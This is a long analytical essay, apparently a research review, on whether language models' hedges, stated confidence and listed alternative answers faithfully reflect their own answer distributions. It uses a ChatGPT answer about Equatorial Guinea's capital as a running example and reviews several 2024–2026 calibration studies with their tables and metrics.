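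Instructing Gemini Ultra to hedge uncertain answers raised its score on PopQA to 0.70, the highest in the study. When the prompt also included worked examples, GPT-4 reached 0.63 on the same questions, but Gemini Ultra fell to 0.53. Every other combination of model, prompt and question set scored below 0.6. Even in two of the best cases, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated, with the models hedging some answers they would have repeated and flatly stating others they would have contradicted.

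Gemini Ultra scored 0.70, slightly less than it would have by saying "likely" every time. All five models are long out of date, so these results are mainly useful as a baseline. They also show how much depends on the prompt, because Freiberger asked ChatGPT for its confidence, and the older models, at least, expressed no doubt unless asked.

### Evidence from 2026

In their May 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues report that current leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on cMFG, and conclude that expressed uncertainty is only weakly aligned with intrinsic confidence. This suggests little progress in two years. But the paper gives the range only in a one-sentence summary in an appendix, without a new experiment or a list of the models covered.

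In a paper from the same month, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge precisely, with at most one hedging phrase per sentence. For each model, they defined a phrase's meaning as the average intrinsic confidence of all the sentences in which the model used it. This method allows for models that use hedges in unusual ways. If a model said "perhaps" only when it would repeat its answer 90% of the time, a reader who knew this could still infer the model's confidence from the word.

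The averages for Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, show what went wrong. SimpleQA contains short, difficult factual questions, and SciQ contains science exam questions.

| Phrase | SimpleQA | PopQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

This model's consistency depends much more on the question set than on the hedging phrase. Its answers are far more consistent when it uses "possibly" about science than when it uses "probably" about an obscure fact. A reader who sees "likely" therefore can't tell whether the model would contradict its answer often or almost never if asked again.

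GPT-5 had a similar problem. Liu and Cohan measured its average confidence when it used each phrase on one set of questions, then used that average to predict its confidence in new sentences containing the phrase. The error averaged 0.11 when the new questions came from the same set and 0.26 when they came from a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its average confidence barely differed from phrase to phrase, so its choice of phrase conveyed little about its confidence.

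Most models kept their phrases in a roughly stable order from one question set to the next when the absence of a hedge counted as one of the phrases. When it was excluded, the rank correlation between question sets fell from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5 and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, where 1 would mean an identical order. A few models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, still kept a stable order. The others seem to separate hedged from unhedged answers more reliably than they separate degrees of doubt. Even the presence of a hedge can be misleading in individual cases. For example, Qwen3-32B called itself "uncertain" about a person's birthplace although its repeated answers all agreed.

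Some features of the experiment may make the models look worse than they are. When a repeated answer neither supported nor contradicted a sentence, Liu and Cohan counted it as half a contradiction, which lowers the confidence of detailed sentences. They also switched off extended reasoning where they could, and they studied phrases, whereas Freiberger got a percentage. The evidence on percentages is mixed. Ghosh and colleagues found almost no relationship with consistency in small models. Smolin and Wilder's result for capable models was more favourable, but it concerned the models' other judgements and decisions, not repeated answers.

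In a June 2026 study, Gani and colleagues tested seven open models that reason before they reply, on problems ranging from olympiad mathematics to legal questions. They scored the steps of the written reasoning instead of the final answer. A fresh attempt may take a different route, which makes reasoning hard to compare across attempts, so they kept the reasoning up to a given step fixed, generated ten continuations, and counted how many were consistent with the original step. They also estimated confidence from the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and from a combination of token probabilities and the model's activations.

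On the sampling measure, the average cMFG* was 0.66 for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.67 for QwQ-32B. On the other two measures, the averages ranged from 0.73 to 0.78. These averages show little by themselves because the baseline for cMFG* can be high, and the correlations are more informative. Across whole pieces of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the token-based estimate but only 0.10 with sampled consistency, so the wording of the reasoning poorly predicted whether the model would take the same steps again.

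Training a model to reason can widen the gap. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that other researchers had trained on two million examples of long reasoning. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of the model's reasoning steps dropped from 0.80 to 0.46. Its confidence on the activation-based measure rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89, and its cMFG* fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The trained version expressed more hesitation and self-doubt without becoming less confident, which suggests that it had picked up a style from the examples.

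It is unclear how far this applies to the Malabo answer, because a model whose hesitations while reasoning don't reflect its internal confidence might still state its confidence accurately at the end. Yona and colleagues list several encouraging signs, including earlier findings that reasoning models express their confidence better than other models.

### What "likely" means to people and to models

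Some of these results depend on how researchers turn phrases into numbers. If the scoring treats "likely" as 70% but a model uses it for 90% confidence, an accurate hedge loses 0.2 points because the word is assigned a different number. This doesn't affect ChatGPT's 99%, and "completely certain" leaves little room for interpretation, but it could matter a good deal for phrases in the middle of the scale.

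People agree fairly well on average about how much confidence a hedge expresses. In a survey that Liu and Cohan used as a check, the median reading of "likely" was 70%, and the middle half of readings lay between 65% and 75%. For "almost certain", the median was 95% and the middle half lay between 90% and 98%. Researchers usually have a language model rate decisiveness, and the one Liu and Cohan chose gave the two phrases average scores of 0.71 and 0.93. It was less reliable on a collection of 800 texts of varying length, where its ratings correlated with people's at 0.68.

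An average also hides disagreement between readers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents a hedge as a spread of probabilities that different readers might take from it. (The paper uses "faithfulness" to mean a match with the truth, not with the model.) On this view, a phrase that readers interpret very differently has no single correct decisiveness, and small gaps between decisiveness and confidence mean little.

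A model used to judge decisiveness may also be influenced by whether the answer is true. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people and 10 models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and asked how probable the speaker thought the statement was. Seven of the models gave numbers similar to people's. But when the statement could be fact-checked, the models' numbers depended much more than people's on whether it was true. A judge with this bias might rate "The capital is probably Malabo" as more decisive than "The capital is probably Bata" when Malabo is the correct answer. Since models tend to repeat true answers more consistently than false ones, the bias could create a correlation between decisiveness and confidence where none exists. It is therefore unlikely to explain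 the weak correlations that researchers have found.

More recent models interpret expressions of probability much as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) had 19 models rate 11 expressions from 0 to 100, ten times each, and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models as a group ranked the expressions in the same order as people but rated most of them as somewhat more probable. The largest difference was for "possible", which models put at about 51 and people at 37, though people disagree about that word and tend to place it near either 0 or 50. If a model also uses these expressions the way it interprets them, a person who reads "unlikely" in its reply will tend to underestimate the intended probability.

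Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models translate consistently from numbers to phrases and back. They gave each model a number, asked for a phrase that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. The second number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 4.6 for GPT-5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Always answering 50 would produce an average error of about 25. Four smaller models had larger average errors than that, and the results for one of them, Mistral 7B, were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

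GPT-5 was tested in both this experiment and Liu and Cohan's. It loses under 5 points when it translates a number into a phrase and back, but the average confidence behind its phrases on one set of questions is off by 26 points on another. The two errors measure different things, and the larger one includes variation between individual sentences. Still, the contrast suggests that GPT-5 mainly has trouble choosing a phrase that fits its consistency, since it translates well once it has a number. Liu and Cohan's method also largely avoids the objection, because it doesn't depend on "likely" meaning 70%. For small models, difficulty translating between numbers and phrases may well be part of the problem.

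### Repeating the same mistake

Consistency is open to criticism as a measure of confidence because a model can make the same mistake every time. A model trained before Equatorial Guinea changed its capital from Malabo might still give Malabo as the capital in 20 of 20 attempts, with a stated confidence of 99%. It would score 0.99 for faithfulness even though every answer was wrong.

Like the misconception about Sydney, this mistake is not a defect in the measure, but it limits what a reader learns from a faithful hedge. Yona and colleagues collected results on how well various confidence measures, including consistency, separate true answers from false ones. A common score is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For factual questions, the results mostly fall between 0.70 and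 0.85. A measure based on how much the meanings of sampled answers vary averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task.

Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and scores 0.71 on this measure. To reduce its errors to 5% of all questions by withholding low-confidence answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Even if it reported its confidence with perfect faithfulness, users could not identify many of its mistakes.

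A harder criticism is that consistency may misrepresent how confident the model is. Yona and colleagues point to evidence that post-training pushes a model towards its most probable answers and makes it more overconfident than the base model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a base model gives an answer 60% of the time and the assistant built from it gives that answer 95% of the time. If the assistant states a confidence of 60%, its faithfulness score is only 0.65, even though 60% matches the base model and may be closer to the chance that the answer is right. One could reasonably want the assistant to report 60%, but Freiberger's guess was about the probabilities of the ChatGPT that answered her, so the fair comparison is with the answers that the same assistant would give again.

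## Whether the alternatives a model lists are the ones it would give

A consistency score can't show whether ChatGPT would ever give Ciudad de la Paz as its answer, because it counts all answers that contradict Malabo the same way. Kirchhof and colleagues designed a test for the whole list of alternatives in SelfReflect, the study behind the "no" that Freiberger reported. They presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The figures below come from the February 2026 version.

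### What an ideal summary contains

To compare an answer distribution with a single piece of text, Kirchhof and colleagues ask how well each would help someone predict the model's next answer. Imagine one person who has read 50 of a model's answers to the Malabo question and another who has read only the model's summary of what it might answer. If the summary is ideal, both people assign the same probabilities to the 51st answer:

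p(next answer | summary) = p(next answer | 50 samples).

The definition of an ideal summary uses mutual information, a measure from information theory of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A summary is ideal if it has as much mutual information with the next answer as the samples do. The proofs assume that the summary was written from the samples. A model that describes its uncertainty in a single generation, without seeing any samples, doesn't meet that assumption, but one can still compare the predictions made from its description with those made from the samples.

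This standard is demanding. If one answer in 20 is Ciudad de la Paz, a summary that gives only "Malabo" fails. A summary also fails if it names both cities without indicating which is more likely, or if it adds a city the model never gives. The standard applies to supporting details too. If half of the model's replies mention that Malabo is on the island of Bioko, the ideal summary mentions the island as well.

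### The masked-word test

Kirchhof and colleagues turn this standard into a score with a fill-in-the-blank task. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, a summary and a set of samples give the same probabilities for the next answer exactly when they give the same probabilities for every missing word in that answer. A second language model, the judge, fills in the blanks. They chose Qwen2.5 7B Instruct as the judge after finding that a version ten times larger did about equally well.

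The procedure starts with 50 answers from the model under test, sampled at temperature 1, as a reference. Another 50 samples serve as test answers. The program hides one word of a test answer and prompts the judge twice, once with the summary as context and once with the 50 reference answers. Both prompts tell the judge to rely only on that context. Each time, the judge gives a probability for every word that could fill the gap, and the distance between its two predictions is

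*d* = ½ Σ |p(word | summary) − p(word | samples)|,

where the sum runs over the judge's vocabulary. The distance is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The program repeats this for every word except very common ones such as "the", for all 50 test answers, and for 1,000 questions from each dataset. The SelfReflect score is the average distance, which Kirchhof and colleagues multiply by 1,000 for readability. Lower scores are better.

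The judge tends to put nearly all the probability on one word, which would penalize a summary for using a synonym. The program therefore flattens both predictions with a temperature of 5 before comparing them. This matters for rare alternatives because it raises their probabilities. With only two candidate words, probabilities of 98% and 2% would become about 69% and 31%.

Suppose that 49 of the 50 reference answers are Malabo and one is Ciudad de la Paz. The test answer is "The capital of Equatorial Guinea is Malabo", with the last word hidden. The judge's flattened predictions might look like this, with invented numbers and only three candidate words:

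| What the judge reads | Malabo | Ciudad | Bata | Distance from samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 samples | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 | – |
| "Malabo." | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| "I'm 98% sure it's Malabo. Otherwise it's Ciudad de la Paz." | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| "It's most likely Malabo, but it could also be Ciudad de la Paz." | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| "It's most likely Malabo, but it could also be Bata." | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

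The summary with a percentage scores best because it names the right alternative and gives it the right weight. A vague mention of Ciudad de la Paz scores worse here than no mention, since "could also be" suggests a probability well above 1 in 50, and naming Bata scores even worse. If the hidden word were "Equatorial", all four summaries would score close to zero, because the word can be guessed from the question.

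Kirchhof and colleagues give a real example with seven answers to the question of who received the first Nobel Prize in Physics. Four named Wilhelm Röntgen, two named Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman, and one named Henri Becquerel. A summary that mentioned only Röntgen scored 102, where lower is better. Adding the other laureates as less likely lowered the score to 84, and adding that Röntgen discovered X-rays lowered it to 78. A summary that listed the same people but presented Becquerel as the most likely scored 92. Small differences in the score can come from missing alternatives, wrong weights or missing details.

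### How well the score works

To test the SelfReflect metric, Kirchhof and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B answer 3,000 questions 50 times each. Gemini 2.0 Flash then wrote good summaries of the answers and bad ones with key facts changed. SelfReflect gave the good summary the better score in 98.8% of pairs, but several simpler methods also exceeded 90%. A harder test used "almost good" summaries, which left out the less likely answers or the details. SelfReflect still scored the good summary better in 93.2% of pairs, compared with only 47.3% for a language model that graded each summary directly. The results were similar when people wrote the summaries.

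SelfReflect was less consistent on narrower comparisons. When one summary correctly gave all the alternatives with words such as "most likely", and the other gave only the most common answer, SelfReflect rated the fuller one better 85% of the time. The figure was 95% on Natural Questions but about 69% on both TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and SimpleQA, although those two figures come from few cases. The metric is therefore fairly noisy for a single question and more reliable when averaged over many.

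Kirchhof and colleagues got a similar result with multiple-choice questions, where they could compare the percentages in a summary directly with the real distribution over the four options. SelfReflect scores averaged over the whole dataset ranked the kinds of summary in the correct order, but on individual questions their rank correlation with the direct comparison was only 0.65.

People also read ten sampled answers to a question and chose the better of two summaries. Five people rated each pair, on 200 TriviaQA questions. Agreement between SelfReflect and the majority was 0.690, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement between individual people was 0.723, so the metric did almost as well as another person would.

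However, this overall figure includes many easy comparisons with deliberately wrong summaries. The main experiment mostly compares a model's greedy answer with a list the model wrote after reasoning. People often disagreed about which of those two better summarized the model's answers (their agreement with one another was 0.452), and SelfReflect agreed with the majority only loosely (0.329).

### Asking for all the options in a single pass

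The main experiment covered 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Sixteen were ordinary assistants from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Gemma 3, Phi and Ministral families, and most of these had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The other four were reasoning models. Each model answered 3,000 questions, with 1,000 each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

Kirchhof and colleagues compared three kinds of single-pass answer from the ordinary assistants. The first was the greedy answer, with no request for alternatives. For the second, they prompted the model to "summarize all possible answers to this question", mentioning the main ones and using phrases like "most likely" and "could also be" to show which were more likely. They also told it "you do not have to list possibilities that are too unlikely", and asked for a single unhedged answer when the question had a clear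 one. For the third, they gave nearly the same instructions but asked the model to write out its reasoning about the possible answers before summarizing them.

The greedy answer is a strong baseline because, if a model gives the same answer every time, that answer is the best possible summary of its distribution. The table shows six of the models, with scores averaged over the three datasets.

| Model | Questions on which all samples agree | Greedy answer | Direct request for options | Reasoning, then options |
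|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7% | 96 | 95 | 94 |
| Ministral 8B | 25% | 107 | 106 | 105 |
| Phi 4 | 36% | 92 | 92 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 |

Asking for the options lowered most models' scores, and asking the models to reason about the options first lowered them further. Averaged over the 16 assistants, the direct request lowered the score by about 5 points and the reasoning prompt by about 7. Without the four Gemma models, the average drops are about 2 and 4 points.

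Unnecessary options on questions the model answered consistently explain only part of the deterioration. On SimpleQA, Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time on only 18% of questions, so there was usually at least one real alternative to mention. Yet its direct lists scored 99 and its lists after reasoning scored 100, both worse than the 95 for its greedy answers. A better summary was possible, because the model scored 87 when it could read samples of its own answers before summarizing them. If its single-pass lists had usually contained the answers it would actually give, they would probably have beaten the greedy answers on these questions.

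The four reasoning models did no better. QwQ 32B went from 96 for the greedy answer to 105 for a list after extended reasoning, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 went from 96 to 108. Qwen3 32B went from 93 to 96, and Qwen3 8B from 103 to 104.

The two largest deteriorations are hard to interpret, though. Kirchhof and colleagues wanted to sample answers without reasoning, but found no way to turn it off in QwQ and the DeepSeek model. They therefore took both the sampled answers and the greedy answer from Qwen2.5 32B, the ordinary assistant from which both models were trained. In effect, each model's description of its own uncertainty was scored against another model's uncertainty. The Qwen3 models were scored against their own answers, but only those given with reasoning switched off. That leaves evidence from only two reasoning models, with differences of 1 and 3 points.

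### When a list appears

A score doesn't directly show what went wrong, so Kirchhof and colleagues looked more closely at the lists Qwen2.5 72B wrote after reasoning. For 500 questions from each dataset, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether the sampled answers essentially agreed and whether the summary gave one answer or several.

| | Summary gives one answer | Summary gives several answers |
|---|---|---|
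| Samples agree | 18% | 36% |
| Samples differ | 7% | 39% |

The model usually listed several answers whether or not its samples agreed, though it did so somewhat more often when they differed. The samples agreed on 54% of the questions, and the model listed several answers for 67% of those. When the samples differed, it listed several answers 85% of the time.

For a reader who sees only the summary, a list is only weak evidence that the model is divided. Out of every 100 questions, the samples differ on 46. The summary gives a list for 75 of the 100, and the samples differ on 39 of those, or 52%. A single answer is more informative, because the samples differ on only 7 of the remaining 25 questions, or 28%.

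Even these modest changes partly reflect differences in difficulty between the datasets. Harder questions produce both more lists and more disagreement, so pooling easy and hard questions can make the association stronger than it is within each dataset. The percentages below are calculated from the rounded results for each dataset.

| Dataset | Samples differ (all questions) | Samples differ, given a list | Samples differ, given one answer |
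|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 16% | 21% | 8% |
| Natural Questions | 44% | 47% | 36% |
| SimpleQA | 78% | 78% | 82% |

On SimpleQA, a list of alternatives is no evidence of whether the model is divided between answers. On TriviaQA it is weak evidence, but even there the model would usually give its main answer again if asked the same question.

The table can also overstate agreement, because it counts a match whenever the reply and the samples both contain more than one answer, even if the answers differ. Asked when the municipality of Valdivia in Colombia was founded, Qwen2.5 72B replied that the most likely date was 16 July 1679 and that it could also be 15 August 1679. This counts as a match, although the ten sampled answers that Kirchhof and colleagues published range from 1616 to 1886 and none is in 1679. Another reply counted as a match agrees at least partly with its samples. The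 model suggested that a man at a nineteenth-century newspaper was a printer's assistant but could have been a typesetter or proofreader. In eight of the published samples he is a printer, and in two he is a compositor, another word for typesetter.

The examples of unnecessary lists look more like the Malabo answer. Asked for the year of the artist Tatsuo Miyajima's first solo exhibition, the model answered that it was most likely 1988 but could have been 1986. The answer was 1988 in all ten printed samples. Asked at which University of Puerto Rico campus the politician Nydia Velázquez had taught, the model named Río Piedras as most likely and Mayagüez and Cayey as less likely. The answer was Río Piedras in all ten samples. The alternatives fit the questions, but the samples provide no evidence that the model would give them as answers.

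Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the lists mention "arbitrary possibilities". The scores and examples make this plausible, but the most direct test would be how often the listed alternatives appeared among the samples, which they don't report. The lists also bear some relation to the facts. On Natural Questions, another language model judged that the correct answer appeared in 71.3% of the greedy answers, 72.2% of the direct lists and 74.1% of the lists written after reasoning. The increase suggests that some of the added answers were worth mentioning, but it is only modest evidence of quality because a longer answer has more chances to include the correct one.

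### How far the conclusion reaches

Under these prompts, the open-weight models in the study did not generally produce lists that matched their answer distributions. The study does not support the abstract's broader claim that modern language models are "across the board" incapable of revealing what they are uncertain about.

An important limitation is that the model is prompted for the possible answers to a question, not for the answers it would give if asked again. Someone asked for the possible founding dates of a town might reasonably include a date they had seen in one book, even if they would always give another date as their own answer, and a model that does the same is following the instruction. However, the prompts also call for one unhedged answer when there is a clear one, and Qwen2.5 72B listed options for two-thirds of the questions on which its samples agreed. Kirchhof and colleagues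 also failed to teach a small model the task by training it on good summaries, so misunderstanding the instruction is probably not the only problem.

Some form of training might still work despite that failure. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) used rewards to train models to give several candidate answers in one generation. Their sets of answers had better coverage and calibration than those of models trained to give a single answer. But these results show that the sets better match the facts, not that they better match the model's own answer distribution.

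The differences in scores are also small in absolute terms and hard to interpret. The average distance between the judge's predictions rose from 0.091 for Qwen2.5 72B's greedy answer to 0.096 for its list after reasoning, a difference of 5 points. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that the scores mean little without baselines. Even people who had read the samples scored 90 when they summarized this model's answers to a separate set of questions, so the lowest realistic score is far above zero. The model itself scored 84 after reading 20 of its own samples, only about 7 points better than when it named one answer, so a loss of 5 points is substantial by comparison.

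However, a loss of 5 points doesn't have to come from wrong alternatives. In the Nobel example, adding a single detail about X-rays improved the score by 6 points. Lists written after reasoning averaged 303 characters, compared with 105 for greedy answers, and some of the extra text was explanation that the sampled answers didn't contain. Because the metric tests nearly every word of the answers, it doesn't separate errors about the alternatives from differences in detail and phrasing.

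There are exceptions to the general result. Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Ministral 8B scored 2 points better with a list after reasoning than with the greedy answer. On SimpleQA, Qwen2.5 1.5B gained 5 points, compared with 8 from reading ten of its own samples, and Phi 4 and Qwen2.5 3B improved slightly. In a separate test with relevant background from Wikipedia in the prompt, nine models showed differences of at most 2 points between the greedy answer and either kind of list, and Phi 4 and Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better with lists. These exceptions are weak, and the models may have had more room to improve, but they are hard to reconcile with "across the board".

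The method is least suited to a hedge like ChatGPT's, in which one alternative has a tiny probability. Fifty samples would miss a 1% alternative about 61% of the time. The judge would then see only Malabo in the samples, and might score a summary that correctly mentioned Ciudad de la Paz below one that left it out. The classification behind the cross-table is stricter still, because it treats samples as agreeing even if one or two differ, but treats a summary as uncertain if it names even one less likely option. A faithful "99% Malabo, 1% Ciudad de la Paz" would therefore normally fall into the 36% of questions on which the model appeared to hedge without reason. Some of that 36% may be such hedges. As far as ten samples can show, the printed examples are not hedges of this kind, and they attach no small percentage to the alternatives.

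### What is known about newer models

The models in the study were already far behind the leading ones when Freiberger spoke to ChatGPT. The largest had around 70 billion parameters, apart from the somewhat larger Llama 4 Scout, and the study included no GPT, Claude or Gemini model except to write or classify summaries. Larger models didn't produce more faithful lists. In the Qwen2.5 family, switching from the greedy answer to the direct request led to a gain of 1 point for the smallest model and a loss of 3 points for the largest. But larger models also gave the same answer more often, which makes a list less likely to help, so this isn't clear evidence that the ability gets worse with size.

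Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on GPT-5 or a later leading model, although the method needs only the text of a model's answers, so it would work on a closed model. The more recent results from Yona and colleagues, and from Smolin and Wilder, concern how sure a model is of one proposition, not which other answers it lists. The closest evidence comes from studies in which newer models predict other aspects of their own behaviour.

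Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested 18 models on nine types of question about their own outputs. They compared each model with a simple rule based on the model's overall behavior, without information about the particular example. The models did only slightly better than the rule. In one task, a model had to estimate how often its answers would have a certain feature, which is close to estimating a probability in an answer distribution. For one programming problem, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its solution would use at least one of a list of built-in functions, but only one of five sampled solutions did.

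Five samples are few, but if the true rate were 92%, a result this low would occur only about once in 5,000 times. Zeng and colleagues chose the example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. The reply called a certain function the usual way to solve the problem and a manual method a rare alternative, but the model used the manual method in four of the five samples. The reply correctly identified both options but was badly wrong about how often the model would use each. Its reasoning was about how programmers normally write such code, which isn't necessarily how this model writes it.

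*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a similar weakness when models predicted their own rates of behaviour in a range of evaluations. Even when they saw the exact evaluation questions, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was only 0.24. When they instead saw a record of their earlier behaviour, the correlation was 0.19, while another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same records. The models had no apparent advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Many of these evaluations had little to do with factual recall, so the finding is only indirect evidence about whether models list the answers they would give.

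By contrast, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models generally predicted their own outputs better than other models could. One task used ethical dilemmas with two possible actions. They had GPT-5.2 reason about each dilemma several times and recorded the distribution of its choices. Then they asked it to predict its eventual choice without writing any reasoning. The predictions matched the recorded distribution much better than did the choices it made when asked to decide immediately. This suggests that a recent model can have some access to its own answer distribution even in a single pass. But the prompt supplied both options, so the model only had to weigh them. To list alternatives for a factual question, it also has to come up with the answers it would give on other attempts.

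### Questions with one dominant answer

Nearly all of ChatGPT's samples would probably agree on the capital of Equatorial Guinea, so the most relevant results are for TriviaQA, the easiest of the three datasets. Qwen2.5 72B's samples agreed on about 85% of the questions, but the model still listed several answers for 58% of those. Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer every time on 93% of the questions. Its greedy answers scored 91, but its lists scored 99 when it was asked directly and 104 after reasoning. On easy questions, these models often listed alternatives because the prompt asked for them, whether or not their samples contained any.

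Freiberger asked ChatGPT only how confident it was, so the question prompted it less strongly to name a second city than a request for all the possible answers would have. An alternative that a model volunteers might be a better sign of real uncertainty than one it gives on request. The SelfReflect study can't settle this, because it requested all its lists. It does show that a model can give fluent, relevant alternatives with sensible explanations even when its samples all agree. The mention of Ciudad de la Paz is therefore very weak evidence that ChatGPT would ever give that answer, although the 99% could still be almost exactly right.

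## Whether a listed alternative can be justified without matching the answer distribution

Suppose ChatGPT would answer Malabo in every one of a thousand fresh attempts. Its mention of Ciudad de la Paz would then be unfaithful, but it might still have been a sensible thing to tell Freiberger. The government really was planning to move there, and a model that doesn't search the web can't know what has happened since its training. The argument for such a hedge goes like this:

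1. Someone who asks for the capital wants to know which city is the capital now, so the confidence attached to an answer should be the probability that it is right.
2. Without a web search, a model's repeated answers reflect text from before its knowledge cutoff.
3. A planned move is a reason to doubt those answers, and a model can take account of that reason without ever answering differently.
4. A justified hedge can therefore differ from a faithful one.

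The conclusion follows if the other three claims are true, but each can be challenged. Events in Equatorial Guinea soon after the exchange help to test them.

### The move to Ciudad de la Paz

The project dates from 2008. According to *Ciudad de la Paz, nouvelle capitale de la Guinée équatoriale* (2026), the new city was called Oyala until 2017, when it became Ciudad de la Paz. President Teodoro Obiang signed the decree-law that made it the capital on Friday 2 January 2026, and the decree-law was officially published the next day. This is probably why some reports, such as the AFP story *E.Guinea relocates capital to 'city of peace'* in the Daily Tribune, date the change to Saturday. Obiang's stated reasons included the city's mainland location and the rapid growth of Malabo and Bata.

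The presidency, government bodies and state companies have one year from the decree's entry into force to move to the new capital, according to PressAfrik's *« Ciudad de la Paz » déclarée capitale de la République de Guinée équatoriale* (2026). If the decree took effect on publication, the deadline is early January 2027.

With about a month left, the transfer looks far from complete. On 26 July the government called the ministries' move imminent, but it was still reviewing how to divide the offices among them, and members of the government had yet to sign contracts and receive keys for their assigned homes (Government of Equatorial Guinea, *El Primer Ministro coordina los últimos preparativos para el traslado*, 2026). In September, officials met in Malabo to review the building work. The designs for the first four ministry buildings were not yet ready to present, and an international tender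 was to follow (Government of Equatorial Guinea, *El Gobierno evalúa el avance de los proyectos*, 2026). Radio Macuto, a news site critical of the government, reported the same week that employees of the ruling party were still living in Bata because the new capital lacked housing and services (*Ciudad de la Paz, capital de papel y funcionarios en Bata*, 2026). In mid-November the government was still working on the city's master plan with the World Bank (Government of Equatorial Guinea, *Reunión de alto nivel para revisar la Agenda 2035*, 2026).

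An undated World Bank overview of Equatorial Guinea places the ministries in Malabo and Bata "at present". One sentence gives Malabo as the capital, and the next reports that Ciudad de la Paz became the official capital in 2026. Training text from this period will contain both answers, sometimes in the same paragraph.

### What the user wants to know

Most people who ask a factual question want the truth and don't care what the model would say on another attempt. The doctor in Freiberger's example wants to know how likely the second opinion is to be right. A researcher studying the model is an exception.

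A user who already knows about the planned move might count it twice if ChatGPT lowers its confidence because of the plan and the user then lowers it again for the same reason. A number based only on how clearly the training text points to Malabo would be more useful to this user. ChatGPT largely avoided this problem by giving its reason along with the number, so a reader could see what the 1% was for.

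The word "capital" can also mean different things. Ciudad de la Paz has been the legal capital since January 2026, but much of the government has stayed elsewhere, so someone filling in a quiz and someone with an appointment at a ministry may need different answers. Naming a second city can then be useful for a reason unrelated to doubt, because both cities are right in some sense. This complication had not yet arisen in November 2025, and the claim that Freiberger wanted to know the current capital is safe enough.

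### Whether repeated answers would reveal the doubt

The claim about the knowledge cutoff is also mostly right, although text from before the cutoff can contain information about later events. ChatGPT could mention the move only because people had written about the plan. The cutoff is also less sharp than a single date suggests. People keep writing about a month's events for years, so a model's training data contains relatively little about the last few months before its cutoff. The model could therefore also lack information about a change that happened shortly before that date.

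A defender of faithfulness can argue that the doubt would show up in the answer distribution, because a model that reasons before it replies would think of the planned move on some attempts and answer Ciudad de la Paz on a few of them. A justified hedge would then also be a faithful one.

A model's answer distribution can match the probabilities its reasoning supports, but good reasoning tends to make the two differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model always concludes that the capital is Malabo with 95% probability and Ciudad de la Paz with 5%. If it has to give one answer, it should always say Malabo, the more likely city. Its answer distribution is then 100% Malabo, although its reasoning supports only 95%. To make the two match, it would have to answer Ciudad de la Paz in 5 of every 100 attempts. If its probabilities were accurate, it would then be right 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%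 of the time instead of 95%. To be right as often as possible, a model should therefore always give the more likely answer and express its doubt in a hedge.

The defender could instead count the whole reply, not just the answer. If nearly every fresh attempt produced "Malabo, though the government is planning to move", the hedge would be typical of the model. It would earn some credit on the masked-word test in the SelfReflect study, which compares details as well as answers. But a model that attached the same baseless caveat to every reply would earn the same credit. Such consistency has some value, but it isn't a match between the hedge and the probabilities of the answers, which is what Freiberger's guess was about.

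Experiments on a related task show that a model's samples can poorly reflect the distribution it is able to describe. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had models predict how people behave in economic games and answer personality surveys, in a set of tests called *BehaviorBench*. In the main experiments, they prompted a model many times for individual predictions and tallied the results. In an additional experiment, they asked it once for the percentages in the whole population. They then measured how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn each distribution into that of real people. A lower score means a closer match.

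The table shows results for predicting a player's first move, averaged over several games, with all choices rescaled to a range of 0 to 100.

| Model | Distance when sampled | Distance when described |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
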